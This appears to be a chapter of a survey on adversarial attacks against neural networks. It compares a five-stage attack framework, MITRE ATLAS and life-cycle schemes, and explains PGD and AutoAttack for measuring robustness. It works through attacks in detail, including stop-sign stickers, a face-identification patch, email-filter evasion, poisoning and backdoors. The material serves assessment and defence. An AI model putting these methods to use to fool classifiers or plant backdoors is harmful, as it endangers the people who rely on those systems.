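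Application-specific defences exploit features of a task that are hard for an attacker to fake. Speech, for instance, is continuous over time, and an alteration that fools a recogniser tends to disturb that continuity. Detectors come last and look for signs of tampering in how the network processes the input. If a detector flags an input, the system can refuse to act, but it still does not have the correct answer.

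Zhou and colleagues rate 31 defences for strength and complexity. They call a defence strong if it withstands leading attacks such as PGD or C&W on most datasets, and moderate if it withstands most attacks but not strong ones. They use "weak" only for methods that identify altered inputs but do not classify them well. Complexity is high if a defence cannot be used on large networks, moderate if it can but needs additional training, and low if it needs none. The number of defences with each rating, by stage, is as follows.

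| Defence stage | Rated | Strong / moderate / weak | High / moderate / low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Certification | 6 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 2. Training-based | 12 | 7 / 4 / 1 | 1 / 11 / 0 |
| 3. Purification | 7 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 / 3 |
| 4. Application-specific | 0 | none | none |
| 5. Detection | 6 | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 6 |

Stronger protection seems to have greater drawbacks, but this pattern follows partly from how strength is defined. Zhou and colleagues count certification as strong because it comes with a proof, and detection as weak because it does not classify the inputs it catches. A detector that caught every adversarial example would still count as weak, even though it might be the best defence available for a car that can slow down and ask the driver.

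The ratings also don't always follow their own definitions. Distillation, in which a network learns from another network's confidence scores, is rated "weak" although it detects nothing. Two certification methods based on integer programming are rated as having moderate complexity, meaning they work on large networks, but the text says such methods usually don't. Four of the six "moderate" defences list only experiments against single-step attacks, which is little evidence that they withstand most attacks.

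One defence, which adds random layers to the network, raised accuracy under C&W from 0% to 96.9% in the ImageNet results but is rated "weak". The rating may well be a sounder guide than the accuracy figure, because Zhou and colleagues attribute that figure to the attack's poor transfer, which suggests that the attack had been made for the undefended network. But readers cannot reconstruct the rating from the table, and a second team might rate the same defence differently. Later attacks may also overturn other ratings.

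### The traffic-sign classifier, stage by stage

The roadside attacker has stickers and 500 queries to make a car classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. All the results below are invented.

During vulnerability analysis, the attacker trains a substitute network on public photographs and checks which speed-limit sign that network most easily confuses with a stop sign. The assessor has the real network, so they can also record its 4% error rate on unaltered pictures, how many of those errors involve stop signs, and how much a picture of a stop sign must change before the network assigns it each of the other 39 labels.

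In the crafting stage, the attacker takes 100 pictures of stop signs and uses the substitute model's gradient to compute the best sticker colours for each picture separately. The substitute classifies 90 of the 100 as speed limit signs. The assessor should record this as a result about the substitute, together with the sticker area and the computing time.

Post-crafting begins when the attacker shows the same 100 altered pictures to a car of the right model, which uses 100 queries. Only 35 fool it. On a real sign, one set of stickers must also work for the car's whole approach, so the attacker computes four universal designs and uses the remaining 400 queries to test each one on all 100 pictures. The best design fools the car on 48 of them. At this stage, the assessor records the number of queries, the transfer rate and the share of pictures on which a single design fools the car.

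Then the attacker prints the best design and drives past the sign 40 times in different light and weather. The network classifies the sign as a speed limit on 12 approaches, but the car fails to stop on only 3, because its map also shows the junction. An assessor who recorded only the 12 misclassifications would know the attack's success rate but not the harm it caused.

Finally, the attacker redraws the stickers to look like graffiti. Of 50 passers-by, 10 now find the sign suspicious, compared with 30 before. The attacker has to print the new design and test it on the car again, and this time it works on 7 of 40 approaches. The assessor records both changes, since making the sign less conspicuous also lowered the attack's success rate.

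The assessor now has success rates of 90%, 35%, 48%, 30% and 17.5%. Each is correct, but they describe different stickers, networks and conditions, so multiplying or averaging them would be meaningless. The framework has no rule for choosing among them, so two laboratories could assess the same classifier by the same five stages and report success rates as different as 90% and 17.5%.

### How well the analogy fits

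The parallel with advanced persistent threats is weakest at reconnaissance. Intruders collect facts about one organisation, whereas the studies in Stage 1 concern neural networks in general. These studies propose no attacks, so Zhou and colleagues leave Stage 1 out of their table of attacks. The table's 56 rows contain 17 entries for crafting, 26 for post-crafting, 10 for practical application and 3 for imperceptibility. Probing the target network with queries is much closer to reconnaissance, but the framework places it in Stage 3.

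All four studies listed under Stage 1 date from 2019, when FGSM, C&W and PGD were already in use. Analysis can lead to attacks, as the first two stages suggest, but these studies are poor examples of that link. FGSM is a better one, because Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at it from the hypothesis that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Zhou and colleagues discuss that hypothesis in a separate part of their article.

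A bigger problem is that post-crafting does not always follow crafting. Intruders must get into one computer before they can move to the next, but an attacker who uses the Boundary Attack goes straight to the target network and needs no earlier crafting by a Stage 2 method. For such an attacker, the two stages are alternatives. The border between them is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues assign attacks with only black-box access to post-crafting, yet their table marks 8 of the 17 crafting methods as usable with black-box access, 2 of them with black-box access only. They also describe one attack, CAG, under both stages.

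The scheme's stages need not follow a strict sequence, since those of real intrusions don't always do so either. *SAGA* (2024), which uses a seven-stage model from the security company Mandiant, says that four of the model's stages may repeat and that an intrusion need not include all four. *Machine Learning-Enabled IoT Security* (2022) notes that intruders can explore a network while they move through it. However, this flexibility does not explain why the scheme should count a method as movement from a foothold when the method never needed a foothold.

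Transfer attacks also run in the wrong direction for this comparison, from a substitute network to the target. The attacker built and owns the substitute, so fooling it gives no access to anything. The attacker enters the target only when the altered picture fools the target network. In the sticker example, the attacker gained a foothold with the first of the 35 pictures that fooled the car, not with the 90 earlier successes on the substitute. Universal perturbations fit the comparison better, since one success against the target spreads to other inputs.

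Concealment also happens at different times in the two kinds of attack. *Machine Learning-Enabled IoT Security* describes the last stage of an intrusion as clearing away malware, logs and browsing records once the intruders have achieved their goal. An adversarial example has to pass unnoticed while it works, so the attacker must build concealment in beforehand. The first attack in the crafting stage, by Szegedy and colleagues, already does this by searching for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. Stage 5 only changes how smallness is measured. The equivalent of wiping the logs would be something like removing the stickers after the crash or closing the account that sent the queries. Analysts also disagree about the final stage of an intrusion. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* describes its goal as remaining in the system. Zhou and colleagues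 claim only that Stage 5 and the final stage of an intrusion both serve the wish to stay undetected, which is true but doesn't help an assessor much in deciding when to test for concealment.

The parallel between attacks and defences has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues concede that the stages do not correspond strictly one to one, but their table shows a wider gap than this suggests. Every attack it lists in the experiments on defences is a crafting method or a close variant of one, except for an unnamed ℓ∞ attack. None of the six detectors has an entry for stAdv or the other two attacks most focused on escaping notice. The table therefore provides no evidence that detection works against the attack stage it is meant to counter.

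Zhou and colleagues argue that these intrusions often succeed because they combine several kinds of attack in a five-stage workflow, and that a similar workflow should help with attacks on neural networks. But the groups in NIST's definition also have money, expertise and patience, any of which could explain their success. An attacker who has a network's parameters can run FGSM in a fraction of a second, without any later stages. Zhou and colleagues don't compare staged and unstaged attacks under the same budget, which would be needed to show that the stages themselves help. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, doesn't rely on the same inference because it draws its stages from recorded attacks.

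### Poisoning has no stage

Zhou and colleagues include poisoning in their definition of adversarial attacks and explain how it works before they introduce the stages. In one approach, the attacker searches for the training examples that will do the most damage. This takes a lot of computation, because the effect of each candidate appears only after the network has trained on it. In another approach, called feature collision, the attacker alters a harmless-looking training picture until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the picture the attacker wants misread. The altered picture keeps its correct label, so a person checking the training data will probably see nothing wrong.

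Neither approach has its own entry in the table of attacks. One study in the table, on why attacks transfer between networks, covers poisoning as well as evasion, and an attack on clustering programs resembles poisoning because the altered example shifts the borders between groups. The rest of the table covers evasion. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) divides a model's life into six phases, from data collection to updating, and puts all evasion attacks in the deployment phase. By that division, nearly everything Zhou and colleagues list, across four of their five stages, happens during deployment.

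The omission is odd because a backdoor is the attack that most resembles an advanced persistent threat. It gives the attacker a foothold in the trained network that can remain for months without causing any visible fault until the attacker triggers it. An assessor who followed the five stages for the traffic-sign classifier would not look for one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a second network could monitor the training logs for signs of poisoning, but only as an idea for future research.

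### What the stages are good for

The scheme is more useful as a list of jobs that attackers and defenders may have to do than as a sequence of stages. Zhou and colleagues reasonably object that earlier surveys sorted attacks by technique and so hid the relations between them. The audio attack of Yakura and Sakuma combines ordinary crafting with a simulation of the room. P-RGF uses a substitute network's gradient to choose its queries to the target, and so needs fewer of them. A list of jobs helps an assessor see such combinations and notice what is missing. If a supplier reports that its classifier withstands PGD, the assessor knows to ask about universal stickers and road tests.

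The scheme also helps defenders, because defences that act at different points can often work together. Engineers can put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network without retraining it, and run a detector alongside both. As an invented example, suppose the purifier stops 80% of attacks and the detector catches half of the rest. Then 10% get through, provided the detector works as well on attacks that beat the purifier as on attacks in general. An attacker who knows about both defences will look for inputs that defeat both, so the real figure could be much higher. Engineers can use the stages to see where a second defence could go, but they have to test the combination to find out whether it helps.

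The framework classifies attacks but does not measure or score threats, although Zhou and colleagues present it as an attempt at a standard process for evaluating them. Their table of attacks lists only the strategy, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the datasets. It gives no success rates, budgets or numbers of queries, even though its caption includes "the Performance Demonstrated". The stage numbers do not rank danger either. A Stage 2 attack on a website that accepts picture files may do more harm than a Stage 5 attack on a stop sign, and the framework gives an assessor no way to determine which is the greater threat.

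## Stages drawn from recorded attacks and from the model's life cycle

Zhou and colleagues took their five stages from intrusions into ordinary computer networks and fitted attacks on neural networks into them. MITRE ATLAS starts from actual attacks on AI systems. Other schemes divide the model's life into stages, from the collection of its training data to its daily use. "Stage" means something different in each scheme, so a test that covers every stage of one can miss most of another.

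### From the kill chain to ATLAS

Security analysts owe much of their habit of thinking in stages to the kill chain, which Eric Hutchins and two colleagues at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It has seven steps:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruders choose a target and study it.
2. **Weaponization.** They build a malicious file.
3. **Delivery.** They get the file to the target, for instance by email.
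4. **Exploitation.** The file uses a flaw in the target's software to run.
5. **Installation.** It installs a program that stays on the computer.
6. **Command and control.** The program contacts the intruders and takes orders.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The intruders steal or destroy what they came for.

Each step depends on the one before, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any single step. This only works for attacks that go through all seven steps. For example, an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign doesn't install anything or need a command channel.

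MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, dropped the fixed order in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of how intruders behave. ATT&CK sorts behaviour by tactic (what the intruder is trying to achieve) and technique (how they try to achieve it). The October 2026 edition covers 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATLAS uses the same format for attacks on AI systems. MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published the first version in October 2020. More partners joined for version 2.0 in spring 2021, when, according to MITRE, the catalogue got its current name, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. By October 2021 it had 30 techniques and 15 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The data file for version 2026.07, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which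 are narrower variants of a technique. Judging by their numbering, there are at most 37 mitigations (measures against the techniques) and 68 case studies.

Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers any way of reaching the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a substitute network or crafting adversarial examples. So most of ATLAS's stages come from recorded intrusions into ordinary computer networks, and the AI cases came later. This makes ATLAS closer to the scheme of Zhou and colleagues than it first appears.

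The two divide up an attack very differently, though. Zhou and colleagues spread the methods for producing adversarial examples over several stages, while ATLAS puts nearly all of them under one technique, Craft Adversarial Data, which has five sub-techniques. ATLAS also has a tactic called Lateral Movement, but uses the term in its original sense of moving through an organisation's computers. It classes an attack that transfers from a substitute network to the target as Attack Staging.

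Anyone can submit techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and produced its first rapid-response report on a new AI security incident. Companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase contributed to the latest additions. ATLAS can still lag behind ATT&CK, its parent framework. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) announce that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two, but the July version of ATLAS still lists a single tactic. An assessor who cites a tactic or technique should therefore give the version.

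Users can also filter the techniques by maturity, a field that MITRE added in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher levels are "demonstrated", for techniques shown in exercises on realistic systems, and "realized", for techniques used in real incidents.

### A face-identification attack in ten steps

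An ATLAS case study breaks one attack into steps and lists each step's technique, the tactic it served and the step it led to. In case AML.CS0012, which MITRE records in ten steps, a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) aimed to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another.

| Step | What the team did | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance |
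| 2 | Got into the service through a valid account | Initial Access |
| 3 | Reached the interface that accepts pictures and returns identities | AI Model Access |
| 4 | Queried the model to find out which people it could identify | Discovery |
| 5 | Collected similar public data | Resource Development |
| 6 | Trained a substitute model on that data | AI Attack Staging |
| 7 | Computed a visual pattern that fooled the substitute | AI Attack Staging |
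| 8 | Printed the pattern as a patch | Resource Development |
| 9 | Placed the patch in front of the camera system | AI Model Access |
| 10 | Caused the misidentifications it wanted | Impact |

Most laboratory tests of robustness reproduce only Step 7. The team computed the patch by a method known as expectation over transformation, which looks for a pattern that works on average across many viewing conditions:

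$$\delta^\star=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(g(t(x,\delta)),\,y^{\text{tar}}\big)\Big]$$

Here *g* is the substitute model, *y*^tar is the identity the team wanted, and *t* is a random combination of conditions, such as distance, angle and light, under which the camera records the scene *x* with the patch δ in it. The team repeatedly sampled some of these combinations, computed the gradient for each and used the average gradient to adjust the patch.

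Even this step took place away from the target. As described, only two of the ten steps involve the real service processing a picture: Step 4, when the team listed the identities, and Step 10, when the attack succeeded. The other steps were finding an account, collecting data, training, printing and placing. A different operator could have made the same network much harder to attack, for example by checking who opens an account or by not returning names to strangers.

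The ten steps contain no success rate, number of queries or patch size. A second team could follow the outline, but it couldn't check whether it had done as well as the first.

Other cases have even less to do with the network's robustness. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in the headers of the messages it processed. They sent many emails through the filter, trained a copy of the model on the resulting scores, and searched the copy for words that made an email look safe, such as "calculation" and "asset". Emails they wrote using what they had learned then got past the real filter. Proofpoint could have made this attack considerably harder by deleting one line from the headers, without changing the model.

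### Phases of a model's life

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask when an attacker can intervene. They divide a model's life into pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference, which is the use of the finished model on new inputs. A slightly extended version of the training formula shows what there is to attack:

$$\text{output}=f_{\theta^\star+\Delta\theta}(x+\delta),\qquad \theta^\star=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i'\big)$$

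If nobody interferes, δᵢ, Δθ and δ are all zero and every label *y*ᵢ′ is correct.

During pre-training, engineers collect and label the data, and an attacker can change some of the training inputs (through δᵢ) or their labels. ATLAS includes a 2020 case in which an unknown person uploaded many mutated copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share samples. Most of the copies would not run, but MITRE reports that several companies began to classify them as ransomware, which put bad examples into their models' training data.

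An attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest contractor, can change the loss function or the method used to minimise it. This gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning the data alone and is a convenient way to plant a backdoor.

Weight attacks, which change the parameters directly by Δθ, occur in the post-training and deployment phases. In post-training, someone with access to the model file can edit it before it goes into service. In deployment, someone may be able to flip single bits in the memory of the device that runs the model. Even one flipped bit can have a large effect. If a device stores a parameter as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127, flipping the top bit changes 3 to −125.

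Adversarial examples belong to the inference stage, when the attacker can change only the new input, by δ. A backdoor attack also needs this stage, to present its trigger, so Wu and colleagues place backdoor attacks in pre-training, training and inference. They place weight attacks in post-training, deployment and inference. Their companion survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), also arranges defences by life cycle and describes the three kinds of attack as targeting distinct stages. The attacks do enter at different stages, but a backdoor trigger and an adversarial example both arrive as inputs at inference, so a defence that inspects inputs has some chance of catching either.

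Many authors use a coarser division. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), for instance, concentrates on training and inference. An assessor who considers only those two stages could easily overlook one of the cases in ATLAS, in which researchers took finished models out of Android apps and added a small network that detects a visual trigger. When the trigger appears, the app returns whatever the attacker chose. The researchers did not alter the training data or the training process, and nothing unusual happens at inference until someone shows the trigger. A real attacker would also have to get the altered apps onto people's phones, which the exercise did not include.

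The phases can also overlap. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, used its conversations as training data. Users sent it abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they said, and it soon produced abuse of its own in other conversations. Every hostile message was both an input at inference and a training example. Testing the data once before training isn't enough for models that keep learning in use.

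### Three meanings of "stage"

In the kill chain, a stage is a step the attacker takes, while in ATLAS it is an aim. One method can serve several aims, so ATLAS lists Evade AI Model under three tactics. Two men in China used it for Initial Access when they fooled a tax office's face check to get into the system. Attackers use it for Defense Evasion when they get malware past a detector, and the red team with the printed patch used it for Impact.

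Assigning an attack to a tactic takes some judgement. MITRE files the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter under Impact but the evasion of malware detectors, which seems similar, under Defense Evasion. Two people coding the same attack might well choose different tactics, and their counts per tactic would then differ.

In the life cycle, a stage is a period in the model's history, regardless of how far the attacker has got. For Zhou and colleagues, a stage is mostly a family of methods, although they took the names from intrusions. Their crafting and post-crafting stages both happen at inference in the life cycle and fall mainly under Attack Staging in ATLAS.

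The life-cycle scheme places the whole roadside attack on the invented traffic-sign classifier in one phase, inference, while ATLAS divides it into eight steps. All the figures are invented, and most come from the earlier walkthrough of the five stages.

| What the attacker does | ATLAS tactic | What an assessor can record | Who could notice or interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the carmaker's publications on its sign reader | Reconnaissance | Which details are public | The carmaker, by publishing less |
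| Downloads photographs of signs | Resource Development | How closely they resemble the training data | Nobody |
| Trains a substitute and computes sticker colours | AI Attack Staging | 90 of 100 pictures fool the substitute | Nobody |
| Borrows a car of the same model | AI Model Access | The dashboard allows 500 queries | The carmaker, by not displaying the labels |
| Tests four universal designs on the car | AI Attack Staging | The best one works on 48 of 100 pictures | The car, if it reports long runs of odd readings |
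| Prints the best design | Resource Development | Cost and sticker area | Nobody |
| Puts the stickers on a stop sign | AI Model Access | 30 of 50 passers-by find the sign suspicious | Passers-by and road workers |
| Waits for the car to misread the sign | Impact | 12 of 40 approaches misread, 3 without a stop | The car's map, and the driver |

An assessor can use the ATLAS sequence to work out what the attacker has to do and where somebody could prevent it. The life cycle shows the phase at which an attack happens, which the table leaves out, but it doesn't help with either of those tasks. If the carmaker has tested the classifier only against stickers, it has tested one phase out of five. Someone could have poisoned the sign photographs two years earlier, or changed the model file on its way to the cars. Zhou and colleagues' families of methods help with the narrower question of which kinds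 of evasion the tests included.

ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, but it labels each mitigation with the phases of the life cycle in which engineers can apply it. The six phases run from planning to maintenance. Deepfake detection, for example, has labels for building, evaluating, deploying and monitoring the model.

### What stages add to measurement

Stages make it possible to report success separately for each part of an attack, as long as every rate starts from the cases that got through the part before. In the invented road test, the 30% rate of misread approaches is about the network and the stickers. The car then failed to stop on a quarter of the misread approaches, and that rate is about the map. If the carmaker removed the map to save money, robust accuracy would stay exactly the same and the car would become far more dangerous. (Multiplying such rates along a whole chain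 needs further assumptions.)

MITRE made a similar recommendation in July 2026, when it added a mitigation called AI Red Team. MITRE advises testers to define separate measures for effects on the AI component and on the overall system, and to record unsuccessful attacks and how the safeguards behaved. If testers did this consistently, the catalogue's case studies would be much easier to compare.

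An incident in ATLAS shows why both sets of measures are useful. In December 2022, Norton researchers found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). The makers of the pages had apparently changed the logos by hand, with simple tricks. The pages got past the model that recognises imitated brands, but MITRE reports that other parts of the detector flagged them anyway. An assessor who tested only the logo model would have recorded a successful attack, while one who checked only the final decision would have missed the logo model's failure. Apruzzese found no real case of adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, but this incident shows that there was at least one elsewhere.

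The steps also give defenders more places to act. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on evasion, argues that in practice a defence should work with other defences to hamper the attacker at every step, giving people time to react. It criticises researchers for focusing on the model and neglecting the system around it. It also says that even the best evasion attacks have weaknesses, such as very conspicuous reconnaissance, but that defenders get no chance to exploit them because evaluators usually assume an attacker who adapts to the defence.

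This is a fair complaint about black-box attacks that need thousands of queries, since an operator can see the queries arrive. The complaint is weaker when the attacker works on a substitute model. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of the staging offline, where it is hard to prevent, and nobody could interfere with three of the eight steps in the roadside attack. An attacker may also find a way around a blocked step. If the dashboard stopped showing labels, the attacker might print the design that worked best on the substitute and hope it transfers. The carmaker would then need to measure how much less effective the attack becomes, rather than assume the change has stopped it.

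When an assessor uses the stages as a checklist, an empty row is not necessarily a fault. The roadside attacker doesn't need to steal passwords, so a test of the stickers doesn't need to include Credential Access. But the assessor has to decide to leave a stage out and give a reason, rather than overlook it.

### Order and frequency

ATLAS displays its tactics in a row from Reconnaissance to Impact, but an attack need not follow that order. In the face-identification case, the team moved from Discovery, the tenth tactic, back to Resource Development, the second, and returned there again to print the patch after computing it. The team used AI Model Access once through the service's interface and once through the camera, and skipped more than half of the tactics. An assessor therefore can't conclude from a failed attempt at one tactic that everything to the right of it is safe, as the logic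 of the kill chain would suggest.

The catalogue also doesn't show how often attacks happen. Of the 41 case studies numbered 0 to 10, 25 to 36 and 50 to 67, 30 are exercises by researchers or red teams and only 11 are incidents. Exercises show that an attack is possible, but their number depends on what security researchers find interesting. Nearly all of the 18 newest cases concern chatbots, AI agents or the software around them, and none is about an altered picture or file that fools a classifier. The whole field has turned to chatbots and agents in the meantime, so this may not mean that attackers have lost interest in classifiers.

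Dates are also an unreliable guide. The ATLAS collection has roughly doubled in under a year, from 33 case studies in September 2025, but many of the additions describe events from 2024 and 2025. The phishing incident of December 2022 entered the catalogue almost three years later. Because people mostly write up attacks that worked, the share of successes among the cases is very weak evidence of an attacker's chances. The maturity levels don't solve the problem either, because one incident is enough to make a technique "realized".

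The advice on red teams is that testers should choose attacks by likelihood and severity. They can find candidate attacks in ATLAS, but they need another source for the likelihood.

Researchers have also extended the stage idea to systems that have almost no record of attacks. *Entangled Threats* (2025), by Pascal Debus and colleagues, proposes a kill chain, modelled on ATLAS, for quantum machine learning, in which part of the model runs on a quantum computer. It includes attacks with no counterpart on ordinary machines. On a shared quantum computer, for instance, one customer's operations can disturb neighbouring qubits, the units that hold the data, and corrupt another customer's results. The paper argues that the literature treats such attacks in isolation and often makes unrealistic assumptions about the attacker, and that a kill chain would show which attacks enable others. That seems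 a sensible use of stages, but the chain is assembled from published research, so its links are hypotheses about how attackers might combine these attacks, and nobody can yet check them against real attacks.

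## Measuring robustness with a standard set of attacks

An assessor can learn from ATLAS or the five-stage scheme which attacks exist, but neither measures robustness. To measure the traffic-sign classifier's robustness under the laboratory attacker's threat model, someone has to choose an attack program and its settings, and a poor choice can make a fragile network look robust. Researchers now mostly avoid this choice by running the same set of attacks on every network.

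### Projected gradient descent

FGSM often fails because the gradient at the original picture describes only the immediate surroundings, and its single step goes well beyond them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

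Here *x*^(k) is the picture after *k* steps and η is the step size. *S* is the set of allowed pictures, and the projection *P_S* replaces a picture outside *S* with the nearest one inside it. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts from the original picture or from a random point within the budget.
2. The program computes the gradient of the loss for every value in the picture.
3. It moves every value by η, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
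4. The projection clips any value that has left the budget or the range from 0 to 1.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, for instance 100 times, and checks whether the label has changed.

Projected gradient descent increases the loss, despite its name. If an input value starts at 0.500 and the budget is 0.031, the value must stay between 0.469 and 0.531. Three upward steps of 0.010 bring it to 0.530. A fourth would bring it to 0.540, so the projection moves it back to 0.531.

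PGD is also part of the most successful defence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), adversarial training replaces each training picture with the worst altered version that PGD can find, then takes an ordinary training step on it. Danskin's theorem, a classic result about optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst version also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. But a network trained this way has already learned from the kind of examples that a PGD test uses, which is a good reason to test it with other kinds of attack as well.

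### How PGD overstates robustness

Suppose the loss in the one-value example is highest at 0.520. With a step size of twice the budget, the value jumps from 0.500 to the upper limit, then moves back and forth between the lower and upper limits without coming near 0.520. With a step size of a hundredth of the budget, it reaches only 0.506 after 20 steps. In both cases, the attacker may report failure even though a damaging value was available.

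Running PGD for more steps does not reliably make it a stronger attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes against well-known defended networks. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value they reached by other means. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

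The choice of loss can do more damage. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, the most common training loss for classifiers. Let *z_i* be the network's raw score for label *i* and *p_i* the probability it computes from the scores. The loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y,\qquad \nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct label, *p_y* is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. For example, if a network with only two labels scores them 2 points apart, the wrong label has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision the same but reduces the wrong label's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using the usual 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow, which is one form of gradient masking.

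Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and seemed to classify 79.67% correctly under an attack that used the cross-entropy loss. When they changed the loss, accuracy fell to 44.50%. The second attack also used five random starts, but those probably explain little of the difference, because dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective.

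### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to prevent tuning mistakes by leaving the user no settings to choose. It runs four attacks, including two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its step size automatically.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and blends each step with the one before. At fixed checkpoints, it may halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so that a long search with large steps comes first. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (16 or fewer of 22 at the first checkpoint), or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since. After halving, it returns to the best picture found so far and searches more closely around it.

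The first version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The second uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for the raw scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier gives a stop sign scores of 9 for "stop", 7 for "no entry" and 4 for "give way", with all others lower. The loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

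AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong labels one at a time. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, this covers every wrong label. The traffic-sign classifier has 39 wrong labels, so AutoAttack would not target 30 of them.

The new DLR loss seems to matter more than the step rule. On 43 defended networks, PGD with cross-entropy and its most successful fixed step left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. APGD lowered that to 54.00%, and changing to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. A skilled tester could therefore have come close to APGD with a well-chosen fixed step, but the automatic rule doesn't require that skill.

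The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change instead of the worst change within a budget. It treats the border between the correct label and a rival as if it were flat. For a flat border, the ℓ∞ distance is the lead in score divided by the sum of the sizes of the lead's gradient:

$$d_\infty=\frac{z_y-z_t}{\|\nabla_x(z_y-z_t)\|_1}$$

For example, an invented lead of 2 and sum of 100 give a distance of 2/100 = 0.020, which is within the budget of 0.031. Real borders curve, so FAB repeats the estimate as it moves. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the method works for the ℓ1 (the sum of all the changes), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

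The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking the gradient does not stop it. It is included to catch failures of the other three attacks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe it as a random search. The program picks a square at a random position, changes its colours by as much as the budget allows and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains. In AutoAttack, Square Attack may send 5,000 queries per picture and see the scores for all labels. The roadside attacker has 500 queries and sees only the final label, so Square Attack's success rate is a poor guide to that attacker's chances.

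Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. The table shows how often each attack alone lowered robust accuracy below the published figure, and how far, at worst, it fell short of the strongest attack.

| Attack | Search method | Below the published figure | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient, within a fixed budget | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
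| APGD with targeted DLR | Gradient, within a fixed budget | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Gradient, smallest change | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random squares, scores only | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Together, the four attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 of the 49 cases. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a test that used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein say that evaluations were wrong even in papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

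### Why every attack has to fail

A network is robust on a picture only if no allowed change produces a wrong label. One adversarial example is therefore enough to settle the matter, and it makes no difference which attack found it. AutoAttack gives each attack only the pictures that survived the earlier ones. With *n* pictures and attacks *a*, the result is

$$R_{\text{measured}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;R_{\text{true}}$$

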